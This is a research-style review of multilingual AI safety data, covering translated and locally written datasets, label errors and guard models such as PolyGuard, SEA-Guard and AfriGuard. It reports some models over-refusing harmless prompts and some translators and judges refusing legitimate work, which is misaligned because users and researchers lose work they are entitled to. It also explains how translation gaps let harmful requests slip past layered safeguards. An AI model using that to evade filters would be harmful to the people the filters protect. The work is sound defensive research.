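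Safety experts covering 11 of the languages rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some said the prompts labeled harmless could be harmful in certain situations. A model trained to answer these prompts may learn to answer some that a native speaker would want it to refuse. The disputed labels also make the test for excessive refusal too strict. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% of the harmless prompts in the main test, and some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

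Local names didn't make the prompts more dangerous on average. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 5.3% of the translated prompts harmfully and 2.6% of those with local names. Olmo's rates were 13.7% and 11.9%. Of the eight models, only the smaller of the two original Apertus models did worse with local names, at 12.2% compared with 10.1%. The prompts with local names are a selected subset, so the two groups don't contain the same requests. Some requests succeeded only with a local name, so testing with local names can still reveal failures that translations miss.

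*How I Aligned Your Model* reports that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Because the training prompts come in matched harmful and harmless versions, a model can't do well on them just by refusing more. But the held-out WildGuardMix requests went through the same templates and models as the training data, so they have the same weakness as PolyGuardPrompts. Results on prompts written independently by native speakers would be more convincing.

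### Translating every request into English

A developer can translate each incoming request into English and use the English safeguards, instead of translating the training data. Bansal and Mishra note that existing systems often do this. The approach is attractive because every improvement to the English safeguards then helps all languages, and the developer needs no safety data in the other languages.

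The drawback is that every layer that reads the translation now depends on the same translator. In the invented example from the start, three layers each missed half of the harmful requests in language L, and 12.5% got past all three. Suppose the two classifiers now read English translations of the request and the answer, while the model still reads the original. After a good translation, each classifier misses 5%. In one case in ten, the translator loses whatever made the conversation harmful, and both classifiers pass it. The share that gets through is then

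0.5 × (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 5.1%

This is less than half of the original rate, so even a mediocre translator helps in this example. But each classifier now misses 14.5% of harmful requests on average, and a developer who assumed the classifiers fail independently would expect only about 1.1% to get through. Translation errors account for about 98% of the requests that actually get through. Better English classifiers would therefore make almost no difference, and the developer would have to improve the translator or add a safeguard that reads L directly.

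If the model also reads the translation instead of the original, a garbled request is less likely to produce a harmful answer, because the model never sees what the person asked. But mistranslation also means that ordinary users get answers to questions they didn't ask. A person in distress whose message becomes something harmless in English might get no help.

Evidence on real translators suggests caution. *SEALGuard*, a paper on Southeast Asian languages, reports that naive translation reduced performance. In the Igbo experiment described earlier, GPT-4o's safety labels often depended on which system had translated the answer into English. A guard that reads translated Igbo could have the same problem.

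A translation model can also refuse to translate harmful text. When Astroware translated its harmful training examples, the models typically refused 5% to 20% of them in each language, and more in low-resource languages. One refusal in Swahili got past an English keyword filter and entered the data with a harmless label. In a live system, a guard that receives a refusal in place of the request might well label it safe. The developer can prevent this by blocking any request that fails to translate, but that would also block innocent messages, probably most often in the languages with the least data.

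## Does translation copy the errors of English labels?

Translation does copy the errors of English labels. Developers who translate a safety dataset usually give each translation the label of its English source without judging the translated text again, a practice called label propagation. A wrong label therefore stays wrong if the translation is faithful, and a poor translation can also make a correct label wrong by changing what the text means. It is hard to say how often each happens, because few researchers have people check the labels in the other languages.

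### How an item in PolyGuard's data gets its label

Most of PolyGuardMix, the training data for the guard PolyGuard, comes from 86,759 English items in the training set of WildGuardMix. According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote most of the prompts to be harmful or harmless, and other models wrote responses that complied or refused. GPT-4 then checked whether the results matched the intended labels. The labels for 1,888 prompts from real conversations came from OpenAI's moderation service.

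They also compared 500 of GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators. The two matched on whether the prompt was harmful for 92% of items, but on whether the response was harmful for only 82%. The mismatches can't all be counted as GPT-4's errors, because people disagree about these items too. On the test part of the dataset, three annotators per item reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses.

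Kumar and colleagues then used Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o to each label the kinds of harm in the English items. Where these labels conflicted, Kumar and colleagues used WildGuardMix's existing labels and a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to choose the final label. They copied that label to the item's translations in 16 languages, which brought the dataset to 1.47 million items, including the English originals. A wrong English label therefore appears 17 times.

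Llama 3.1 405B tended to settle conflicts by finding a violation, and the final labels list harms more often than the labels from either Llama Guard 3 or GPT-4o. The final labels therefore probably mistake harmless text for harmful text more often than the reverse.

The other 0.43 million items are real conversations in many languages. GPT-4o alone labelled these, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly outside English. Their labels can't contain errors carried over from English labels or caused by bad translation, but no second model checked how well GPT-4o had read each language. It may misread some of them. In the tests for *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o labelled Igbo answers harmful more often after they were translated into English. PolyGuard's 17 languages are much better covered than Igbo, so the problem is probably smaller there.

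GPT-4o also translated the test set and labeled which MultiJail and XSafety prompts are harmful. If it consistently mislabels prompts on some topic, the same error could appear in both the training and test labels, and PolyGuard would score higher for repeating it.

### Inherited errors, translation errors and omissions

A translated dataset can mislead a guard in three ways, which need different remedies.

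| Problem | What went wrong | Example | Does comparing the translation with the English reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | The English label was wrong. | A model labels a programmer's question about killing a computer process as harmful, and every translation keeps the label. | No |
| Translation error | The meaning changed but the label did not. | A question about hot-wiring a car becomes one about warming it up, still labelled harmful. | Yes |
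| Omission | The harm never appeared in the English source. | No English item contains a particular Nigerian ethnic insult, so there is nothing to translate. | No |

A dataset can have serious gaps even when every label is correct, so counting wrong labels will not reveal what is missing. Only data from outside the English source can fill those gaps.

Developers' quality checks mostly look for translation errors. The annotators for *AfriGuard* labelled each English prompt safe or unsafe, then marked its translation into their own African language as good or bad, but didn't judge the safety of the translation. This catches wrong English labels and clear changes of meaning, but misses accurate translations that sound more threatening, or less, to a speaker of that language than the English does to an English speaker.

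*CultureGuard* describes a pipeline that checks its translations automatically. The pipeline translates each item back into English, and an English guard model labels both the original and the back-translation. The item stays in the dataset only if the two labels match. If the guard mislabels the original, it will probably mislabel the back-translation in the same way, and the item will pass. The check can also discard a good translation because translating it back introduced an error.

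A different step in the same pipeline can catch some inherited errors. When a model adapts an item to another culture, for instance by changing names and festivals, four models vote on a new label. The pipeline keeps the item only if the vote matches the original label, so it removes an item with a wrong English label when the majority votes correctly. However, one of the four voters is a PolyGuard model, so errors in PolyGuardMix could affect which items enter the next dataset.

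Whether a label is wrong also depends on which safety rules apply. *YuFeng-XGuard* combined many public datasets and removed about 10% of the data because the sources applied inconsistent safety standards. A developer who translates such a mixture without filtering it first will copy the contradictions into every language.

A labelling error can also cause a translation error. LLMs may refuse to translate harmful text, but conventional systems such as Google Translate usually don't. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) therefore used an English guard to identify the unsafe items, about 5% of the data, and translated them with Google's system. Any unsafe item that the guard missed would go to an LLM, which might return a refusal instead of a translation.

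### What PolyGuard's human check measured

The crowdworkers who rated 50 of Kumar and colleagues' translations in each language also judged safety. Three people labelled each English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Kumar and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.46 among the crowdworkers, although the values they list for each language average about 0.41. Alpha averaged 0.94 between the majority labels for the English text and its translation.

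If about half of the labels were "harmful", two labels would differ by chance about 50% of the time. An alpha of 0.46 then means that two crowdworkers gave different labels to the same text about 27% of the time, and that the three split two to one on about 40% of texts. An alpha of 0.94 means that the majority label changed for only about 3% of items after translation. It never changed in French, Spanish or Swedish, but it changed for about six of the 50 items in Japanese, where alpha was 0.76.

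So translation seldom changed the crowdworkers' verdict, but that verdict was often uncertain to begin with. If the dataset labels an innocent English question harmful and the translation is faithful, the crowdworkers will call both versions safe, and the item will count towards the 0.94 even though its label is wrong in both languages.

Each item the crowdworkers labeled already had a label in the dataset, so comparing the two could have tested the dataset's labels directly. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the two matched.

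The 0.94 may also be too high because the same people labelled both versions, and someone who has just called the English text harmful may be reluctant to call the translation safe. Using the same people does keep differences in strictness between labellers from looking like translation errors. A separate group that saw only the translations would show how much the first label influenced the second.

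*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison of PolyGuard's Polish labels with a person's. One annotator relabeled 130 translated items. Judging by the reported percentages, about 75 came from PolyGuardMix and about 55 were the researchers' own translations from WildGuardMix.

| Source of the Polish items | Rated highly fluent | Macro-F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1, type of harm |
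|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardMix | 91% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| WildGuardMix | 69% | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The more fluent Polish translations had the less accurate safety labels. PolyGuard's extra round of machine labelling may have added errors, but with so few items the difference could easily be chance. The annotator also followed the rules of Krasnodębska and colleagues' own dataset, which may differ from PolyGuard's rules. WildGuardMix did worse on the type of harm, probably because the researchers had converted whole groups of its categories into Llama Guard's. A developer who merges datasets can introduce errors this way before translating anything.

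In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to factual errors, a lead annotator labelled English translations of the responses. Native speakers of each language then checked the labels against the original text and sometimes changed them. The paper suggests that machine translation may distort how people perceive a response. This method would also suit safety data, though people who start from a suggested label may accept it too readily.

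### How often does translation change whether a text is harmful?

Earlier research on machine translation looked at harmless text that becomes offensive. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, translated 472,991 English sentences, most of them mentioning some group of people, into 164 languages. They searched the results for words on lists of insults and obscenities. None of the English sentences contained such a word, but up to 5% of the translations did, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. (The researchers had left out languages with rates above 5%, because the word lists for those were faulty.)

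Machine translation can add insults that aren't in the English text, as when "gangly" became a Catalan insult. Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much each translated word depended on the English sentence. A little under half of the added offensive words depended on it a good deal, which suggests mistranslation. The rest were more likely to have no basis in the English. The rate of added insults had almost no correlation with a language's overall translation quality, so a developer can't rely on a general quality score to find them.

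Those translations came from NLLB-3.3B, which Kumar and colleagues later used for some of PolyGuardMix's languages. Label propagation copies the English label to the translation, so a harmless sentence that gains an insult in translation is still labeled safe, and the guard learns to let the insult through. Costa-jussà and colleagues did not count harmful text that became harmless in translation.

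In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) looked for changes in both directions. They translated several English test sets into 11 languages, including Spanish, Turkish, Persian and Bengali, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Google's Gemma 3 12B then labelled 1,213 prompts as harmful or benign, in English and in every translation, seeing one version at a time.

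A translation and its English source had the same label for 92.6% of items. Of the prompts that Gemma labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign after translation. This share ranged from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

Some of these changes are Gemma's mistakes. Even in English, it agreed with the test sets' own labels on only 88.7% of prompts. On the translations, the average was 86.7%. Because there are only two possible labels, whenever Gemma's two verdicts differ, exactly one of them agrees with the test set. Let *a* be the share of items where only the English verdict agrees and *b* the share where only the verdict on the translation does. Then

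*a* + *b* = 7.4% and *a* − *b* = 88.7% − 86.7% = 2.0%

which gives *a* = 4.7% and *b* = 2.7%. In more than a third of the mismatches, then, it was the verdict on the translation that agreed with the test set. Most of those are probably cases in which Gemma was inconsistent, not cases in which the translation changed the meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues treat the net drop, which was at most 3.5 points in any language, as a rough indication of how much label change translation causes.

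The same arithmetic says something about inherited errors. Gemma disagreed with the test set on 11.3% of English prompts. If it agreed after translation on 2.7%, it must have disagreed both times on the other 8.6%. It therefore repeated about three quarters of its English disagreements in the average translation. Relabelling every translation with the same model would leave most of its English mistakes in place. (Where the test set's own label is wrong, Gemma was right both times.)

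The type of prompt mattered more than the language. Labels matched for 99.2% of items from StrongREJECT, whose requests are plainly harmful, but for about 90% of items from XSTest and JBB-Behaviors, which contain many borderline cases. WildGuardMix may be closer to those two sets, because Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, based partly on XSTest's categories.

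Given the English and the translation side by side, Gemma rated 99.6% of translations as preserving the intent or, for mathematics problems, the content. Estimates of the share of items that translation spoils therefore range from 0.4% to 7.4%, depending on the method. Al Sahili and colleagues warn that LLM judges are lenient in such comparisons. They plan to have bilingual people check 165 pairs but don't have results yet.

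The net drop of 2 points is close to the 3% from PolyGuard's crowdworkers, though the two figures come from different methods and translators. So 2% to 3% is a reasonable guess for fairly well-covered languages. Neither study included languages such as Yoruba or Igbo, where translations are often much worse.

Translation can also leave gaps in the data. In two of the sources that Al Sahili and colleagues used, 978 of 6,820 translations initially failed the format checks. After several retries, only four were still missing. A developer who dropped the failures would have lost 14% of these items, possibly including many of the most harmful ones if the translator tends to refuse them. Across all the sources, 1.2% of items passed the format checks even though their text was still in English. Their labels are correct, but a guard trained on them would learn nothing about the other language.

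### The same wrong label in 16 languages

An invented example shows why inherited errors and translation errors have different effects. A developer has 10,000 English items, 5% of them mislabeled, and translates them into 16 languages. In each language, translation changes a random 7.4% of items from harmful to harmless or the reverse. The 7.4% is the full mismatch rate from Al Sahili and colleagues, so it probably overstates how often translation changes the meaning.

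If *N* is the number of items, *e* the English error rate and *f* the share that translation flips, each language has

inherited errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *f*) = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.926 = 463

new errors = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f* = 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.074 = 703

Translation also flips 37 of the 500 mislabelled items, which happens to make their labels correct, so each language inherits 463 errors. In total, 1,166 labels (11.7%) are wrong in each language, compared with 5% in English.

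| Invented example | Wrong in any one language | Wrong in both of two given languages | Wrong in all 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items with a wrong English label | 463 | 429 | 146 |
| 9,500 items with a correct English label | 703 | 52 | 0 |

Translation introduces more errors in each language than it copies from English, but the new errors affect different items in different languages. For example, an item that becomes wrong when translated into Thai is usually still correct in Polish. A wrong English label stays wrong in nearly every language, because it becomes correct only if a translation accidentally reverses the item's meaning.

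If the English labels wrongly mark questions about medicine doses as harmful, translation repeats the error in 17 languages, and the guard gets no correct examples to offset it. Random errors in individual languages add noise rather than a consistent pattern, and the correct versions in other languages partly offset them.

Errors copied from English labels don't create a gap between languages. A guard that learns from them to block harmless questions about medicine doses will do so in both English and Thai, so its scores in the two languages may be similar. If the test labels come from the same English source, the test may not reveal the mistake. Translation errors and omissions are more likely than copied label errors to make a guard perform worse in other languages than in English.

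Real translation errors cluster on certain items, because translators tend to stumble over the same slang and borderline prompts flip more often than plain ones. Suppose half of the items never flip and the other half flip 14.8% of the time. Each language still has 703 new errors, but the number shared by any two languages doubles from 52 to 104. Using one translation system for all the languages could increase this overlap further.

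New errors outnumber inherited ones only if *f* is larger than *e*. With a flip rate of 3%, the example would have 485 inherited errors and 285 new ones. For responses, where GPT-4's labels differed from the human majority on 18% of items, inherited errors are probably the larger problem. A developer would then gain more from having people recheck the English labels than from buying better translations. Each correction in English also carries over to every language.

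Several safeguards can share these errors. The refusal training data in *How I Aligned Your Model* and the guard data in PolyGuardMix both start from WildGuardMix. If WildGuardMix labels one kind of harmful request as harmless, a developer who uses both collections might train neither the model nor the guard to stop such requests in any language.

### Do the errors reach the trained guard?

A limited search found no study that traces specific label errors from an English dataset through translation to a trained guard's mistakes, though two experiments come fairly close.

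When Kumar and colleagues removed poor translations from PolyGuard's training data, one guard improved and the other got worse, as described earlier. They filtered on the quality of the translations, not the labels, so a faithful translation of a mislabeled English example would have stayed in the data. The filter was also inaccurate. It found only 73% of the translations that GPT-4o had rated as bad, and 30% of those it flagged had a better rating.

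Krasnodębska and colleagues trained three models on human-labelled Polish data and some translated WildGuardMix items. They then added about 135,000 Polish items from PolyGuard's data. On a test with human-checked labels, all three models got better at telling safe text from unsafe. Llama Guard 3's macro-F1, for example, rose from 0.89 to 0.94. Its score for naming the type of harm fell from 0.58 to 0.49, but the other two models improved on that task too. For telling safe text from unsafe, the benefit of the extra data outweighed the harm from any errors in its labels.

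Even this result may hide some inherited errors. Llama Guard produced the first labels for Krasnodębska and colleagues' test, and people then reviewed those labels. Llama Guard 3 also helped to label PolyGuard's data. If the reviewers left some of Llama Guard's mistakes uncorrected, the test would count those mistakes as correct answers from a guard that had learned them.

Researchers could test this by planting errors. They would label one harmless topic as harmful in the English data, translate the data, and train a guard on it. They would then count the guard's false alarms on that topic in each language, including some languages left out of the training data. They would train a second guard on data with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random across the translations. If the reasoning above is correct, the first guard will raise the same false alarm in every language, while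 the second will make somewhat more mistakes of all kinds. Native speakers would have to label the test items independently of the English source.

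## What do locally written data and native-speaker labels add?

Correcting the labels on translated data can't add harms that are missing from the English source. To cover those, researchers need material that originates locally, and guards do much worse on some of this material even in English. Native speakers can also judge what counts as harmful where they live, though they often disagree. Their time is expensive, so language models write or label much of the data that researchers describe as local.

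### Translated, adapted and locally written items

A translated item keeps the situation from the English original. An adapted item, which researchers also call transcreated, changes names, institutions or other details to suit another place. A locally written item is composed from scratch by someone who knows the place.

For example, a translated request about rental fraud might keep an American lease, and an adapted one might replace the landlord's name and bank with Korean ones. A Korean writer might think of *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that nobody would discover *jeonse* fraud by translating generic English prompts.

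*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes all three kinds of item among its roughly 45,000 items in 12 languages. Comparing scores by type within a language could show what translated tests miss. But Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) note in *SalamahBench* that LinguaSafe doesn't report how its 4,030 Arabic items divide between types. Any such comparison would also need care, because locally written items may cover different subjects from translated ones.

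Researchers can also start from local rules. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its harm categories from 17 regional sources of AI regulation and treats Canadian French separately from other French. These sources cover what regulators have written down, but may leave out customs that everyone in a country knows.

### A gap that remains in English

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, provide the best evidence for separating language from local knowledge. They tested 20 models and four commercial services as guards, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The benchmark has three parts:

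- For the general part, native speakers edited machine translations of 600 items from English safety datasets.
- For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers chose local topics and wrote safe and harmful prompts about them, in English and their own language.
- For the "content generation" part, the researchers listed things people should not do in each country and put them into three templates, such as a request for an article encouraging the behaviour. Four annotators labelled each item, and professionals translated it from English.

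The researchers scored guards by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A guard scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. Lowering that threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect guard gets 100, and one that scores texts at random gets roughly the percentage of texts that are harmful.

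Averaging the published scores of all 24 systems on requests gives:

| Part of the benchmark | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| General | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| In-the-wild | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Content generation | 51.7 | 46.1 |

Average scores are about 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English in every part. Tasawong and colleagues also report a drop of about 36 points on the content-generation prompts, without naming the baseline. The baseline is the general part, since its average is 36.2 points higher in English (87.9 − 51.7) and 36.4 points higher in the regional languages (82.5 − 46.1).

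The English versions of these prompts were nearly as hard for the guards as the versions in languages such as Thai and Tamil, so the guards seem to lack some of the local ideas of harm. Translating every request into English before screening it would recover only the loss caused by language, which is the smaller of the two.

Guards did better on the in-the-wild prompts than on the general ones, even though the in-the-wild prompts mention local festivals, landmarks and public figures. Local references cause little trouble when the intent is clear, but guards have difficulty when the right classification depends on knowing what people in a country would object to.

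However, the 36-point drop probably exaggerates the problem. When annotators reached no clear majority, Tasawong and colleagues labelled the item "sensitive" and counted sensitive requests as safe. The content-generation part has many of these, so a smaller share of its requests is harmful. Even a guard guessing at random would therefore score lower on it. Several systems scored between 30 and 35, which suggests that about a third or fewer of the requests are harmful, compared with about half in the other two parts. For responses, they counted sensitive items as harmful instead, and the drop was only 21 points.

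Unlike ordinary guards, the annotators also followed a rule that a text must be culturally appropriate for people living in the country. A guard that allows a request to encourage bad manners may therefore be applying its own rules correctly. The result shows that the guards don't enforce these cultural norms, but developers still have to decide which ones a guard should enforce.

### Knowing a taboo and applying it

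In another experiment, Tasawong and colleagues told three general-purpose models to consider the country's cultural norms. With this instruction, Gemma-SEA-LION, which was trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, scored 7.3 points higher on requests in the regional languages and 3.5 points higher on requests in English. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o scored slightly lower on requests. The mix of harmful and safe items stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference.

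Without the instruction, Gemma-SEA-LION scored about 65, the same as Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its regional training therefore helped only when the prompt included an instruction to use its knowledge.

Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and use in ten leading models. They tested the models on 20 sensitivities from each of ten countries, such as the association of chrysanthemums with death in France. The models identified an issue 83% of the time when a short question raised it directly, but only 50% of the time when it was a minor detail in a longer task. All ten models did worse on the longer tasks. Many apparent gaps in knowledge may therefore be failures to apply it unprompted. Training examples could teach a model to do so even if they contain no facts new to it.

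### A guard trained on generated local data

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to produce far more such examples than native writers could. A language model wrote guidelines for each combination of country, topic, type of prompt and intended label. Gemma-SEA-LION then wrote prompts as a local person of a given age and sex, and four models wrote responses.

To label each item, a model reasoned about it ten separate times, each time choosing one of five levels from safe (0) to harmful (1). The average level became the item's score:

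*h* = sum over levels of (severity of the level × share of the ten runs that chose it)

Items scoring below 0.33 counted as safe, those above 0.66 as harmful, and those in between as sensitive. If four runs gave 0.5, four gave 0.75 and two gave 1, the average score would be 0.70 and the label harmful. Repeating the reasoning captures some of the model's uncertainty, but if the model misinterprets a custom the same way every time, all ten runs will support the wrong label.

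The researchers discarded items whose label didn't match the intended one or whose content didn't fit the country. They also removed items that a simple word-counting classifier could label confidently, because a guard might learn shortcuts from them. This left about 870,000 items per language.

Thirty-two native speakers then checked 100 items each. They rated 79.5% as good, 12.3% as correctly labelled but awkwardly written, and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labels. If the sample is representative, an average of about 72,000 items per language are poor, though most of the poor items were in Burmese. Burmese was also one of the two languages in which guards did worst on SEA-SafeguardBench, so the generated data is least reliable in a language where guards most need improvement.

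The table compares the largest SEA-Guard with other models on the two cultural parts of that benchmark. The last two rows are averages of the benchmark's published scores. The same calculation reproduces the averages reported for ShieldGemma.

| Model | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 79.5 | 75.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B, without guard training | 81.4 | 66.3 |

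SEA-Guard's 20-point gain over ShieldGemma on responses looks large mainly because ShieldGemma does badly on them. Qwen3Guard comes within 2.4 points of SEA-Guard. On requests, the model that wrote SEA-Guard's training prompts did slightly better than SEA-Guard, though it is more than twice as large. For requests, the training may mostly have transferred the larger model's knowledge to a smaller one.

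The same team built the benchmark and the training data, using the same three labels. Some of SEA-Guard's advantage may therefore come from learning the team's definition of harm, which the other guards were not trained on.

### African languages and useless answers

*AfriGuard* gave native speakers a larger role. xAI's Grok 3 wrote English scenarios for particular African countries, then two safe and two unsafe prompts, with responses, for each scenario. Three native speakers per language checked the scenarios, labels and translations. This produced about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages.

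The researchers trained a guard with 270 million parameters on this data, plus unreviewed English prompts for about 40 countries. They report that it performs competitively with ShieldGemma 9B, which has over 30 times as many parameters. A guard this small could run on cheap hardware, but ShieldGemma 9B is a weak baseline. Its average F1 in the African languages was 53%, on a test where about half the prompts are harmful and guessing would score about 50%. A general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters and extra training on African languages scored 90.6%.

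The researchers also used Grok 3 to generate both the guard's training prompts and its test prompts, asking it for harmless requests and "highly dangerous" ones. The test scenarios were new, but a guard could still learn to tell the two kinds apart by how Grok writes them. Prompts from real users would be a harder test.

The project's data on chat models shows why refusals need native readers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored answers out of 100 for how well they handled the risk and for the quality of their language:

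| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 88 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

In the African languages, many answers were harmless only because they were incoherent, incomplete or irrelevant. *AfriGuard* calls this "incidental non-assistance" and doesn't count it as safe behaviour. Human reviewers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba answers agreed with the judge on at least 87% of labels, so judge error is unlikely to explain the pattern.

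Training on the dataset's prompts and responses turned some of these useless answers into real refusals. The safety score of one African-adapted model rose from 51 to 74 in the African languages. When the researchers trained the same model to write a safety label and category before its answer, its score fell to 39, so the format of the training data can matter as much as its origin.

Useless answers also appear in better-covered languages. Choi and colleagues gave adversarial prompts about local harms to 27 models built for particular countries. Models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more useless ones, meaning irrelevant or incoherent, with a correlation of −0.81. Some negative correlation is inevitable, because an answer can't be counted as both harmful and useless. But in four of the seven models that answered fewer than 35% of prompts harmfully, useless answers outnumbered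 real refusals. Most of the 27 also detected under 15% of the cultural problems hidden in longer tasks, so training on a country's language wasn't enough for them to learn its sensitivities.

The ten leading models gave harmful answers to 34.5% of the American prompts and to between 39% and 57% of those from the other nine countries. These rates are high because the researchers kept prompts that had already worked on other models. The test pairs each language with only one country, so the results can't show whether the language or the local harm caused the difference.

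### Arabic as people speak it

A test in a widely spoken language can still miss the way most people use that language. Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but mostly talk in regional varieties. Abdelnasser and colleagues collected 8,270 harmful prompts in the standard form and translated each into the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties. Because the request stays the same, a difference in a model's answers should come from the variety or from translation errors.

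The effect of dialect depended strongly on the model. The ranking of models stayed largely the same across varieties of Arabic, but a model's results in standard Arabic didn't predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. A model's average safety could also stay steady while it got worse on one type of harm.

The method makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the original wording of some prompts, which is what locally written data is supposed to provide. One of the sources, AraSafe, contains prompts that Arabic speakers typed themselves in several varieties. AraSafe doesn't record which variety each person used, so Abdelnasser and colleagues converted all the prompts to standard Arabic before translating them into the five dialects. The benchmark also contains only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether a model refuses innocent questions in dialect.

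### What native labels cost, and what they can't settle

Checking translations is fairly cheap. *All Languages Matter* reports that two rounds of professional proofreading for XSafety cost $3,000, or about 12 cents for each of its 25,200 translated items. Qin and colleagues report that over 99% of the translations in a random 10% sample passed inspection. But *All Languages Matter* warns that translated sentences may not represent the harms of other cultures.

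Judging harm costs more than proofreading. Tasawong and colleagues paid annotators $18 an hour. Assuming each judgement takes a minute, four would cost $1.20, ten times as much as the proofreading. Even with funding, a team can't always find suitable annotators. Tasawong and colleagues left out Brunei, Laos, Cambodia and East Timor because they found no annotators there who met their requirements.

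The annotator groups are small. *MrGuard* (2025) had a language model write culture-specific variants of its training prompts and relied on one volunteer per language to check that the safety labels still held. *XL-SafetyBench* used two people per country, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and half of them were co-authors. A few educated people can't represent what a whole country finds offensive, even if they can recognise a bad translation.

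In Southeast Asia, annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about general topics. For example, insulting Thailand's royal family is a crime but criticising it is not, and annotators differed on whether criticism was safe. A majority vote would settle the label, and a guard would then enforce the majority's view on everyone. The "sensitive" label at least records the disagreement, but the three guards that Tasawong and colleagues examined usually scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

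High agreement among annotators can also be misleading. All three *AfriGuard* annotators gave the same safety label to 98.8% of prompts, but Grok had written prompts that were meant to be clearly safe or clearly dangerous. The organisers also asked annotators to review their work where agreement was low at first. The final figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Yoruba speakers would agree on a borderline request.

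Working on safety data also exposes native speakers to hate speech, sexual content and self-harm. *AfriGuard* had a model write the prompts partly to reduce this exposure, and gave its annotators training, breaks and access to support. But this meant the model chose which harms to include, and native speakers could only accept or reject its scenarios. They rated nearly all of them as realistic, except in Wolof, where about 85% passed.

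Models can't always do the labelling either, because some refuse. When *AfriGuard* tested possible judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a verdict on 5% of unsafe prompts in English and 36% in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed on 63% and 71%. Dropping those items would remove a larger share of the harmful data in African languages than in English.

### Mixing machine and native work

Most projects combine the two, but they have tested their combinations in different ways.

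| Combination | Project | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models adapt English items and vote on the labels | *CultureGuard* | A 1.3% improvement on PolyGuard with much less data |
| Models write and label everything, and native speakers check a sample | SEA-Guard | Better than other guards on cultural tests by the same team |
| A model writes, and native speakers label and correct; unreviewed English data is added | *AfriGuard* | A small guard competitive with a weak larger one |
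| Models draft local harms, and two native speakers choose | *XL-SafetyBench* | Used to build a test, not to train a guard |
| Two AI judges screen prompts, and people settle disputes | *SalamahBench* | Used to build a test, not to train a guard |

*AfriGuard* left a comparison of its reviewed and unreviewed data for later work, so its results don't show how much the native speakers' work contributed. UbuntuGuard and RabakBench, described earlier, also started with text from local people and used models for much of the rest, but both are tests.

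A developer with a large translated dataset could have native speakers review only the translations on which a model's label differs from the original label. PolyGuardMix has about 1.39 million translations. Having four people judge each one would cost about $1.7 million, at $1.20 per translation. In the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, the two labels differed on about 13% of items. Reviewing that share of PolyGuardMix would cost about $220,000. This would miss every item on which the two labels match but are wrong, so the developer would also need native speakers to check a random sample of the items with matching labels.

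A much smaller set of native labels could help a developer choose a guard's threshold without retraining the guard. A few examples helped Aziz and colleagues do this for their classifiers. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 on SEA-SafeguardBench at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

Developers with larger budgets have little evidence to guide them. A limited search found no study that trained the same model separately on translated, adapted and locally written data of equal cost, then compared the resulting guards on prompts that native speakers had written independently.
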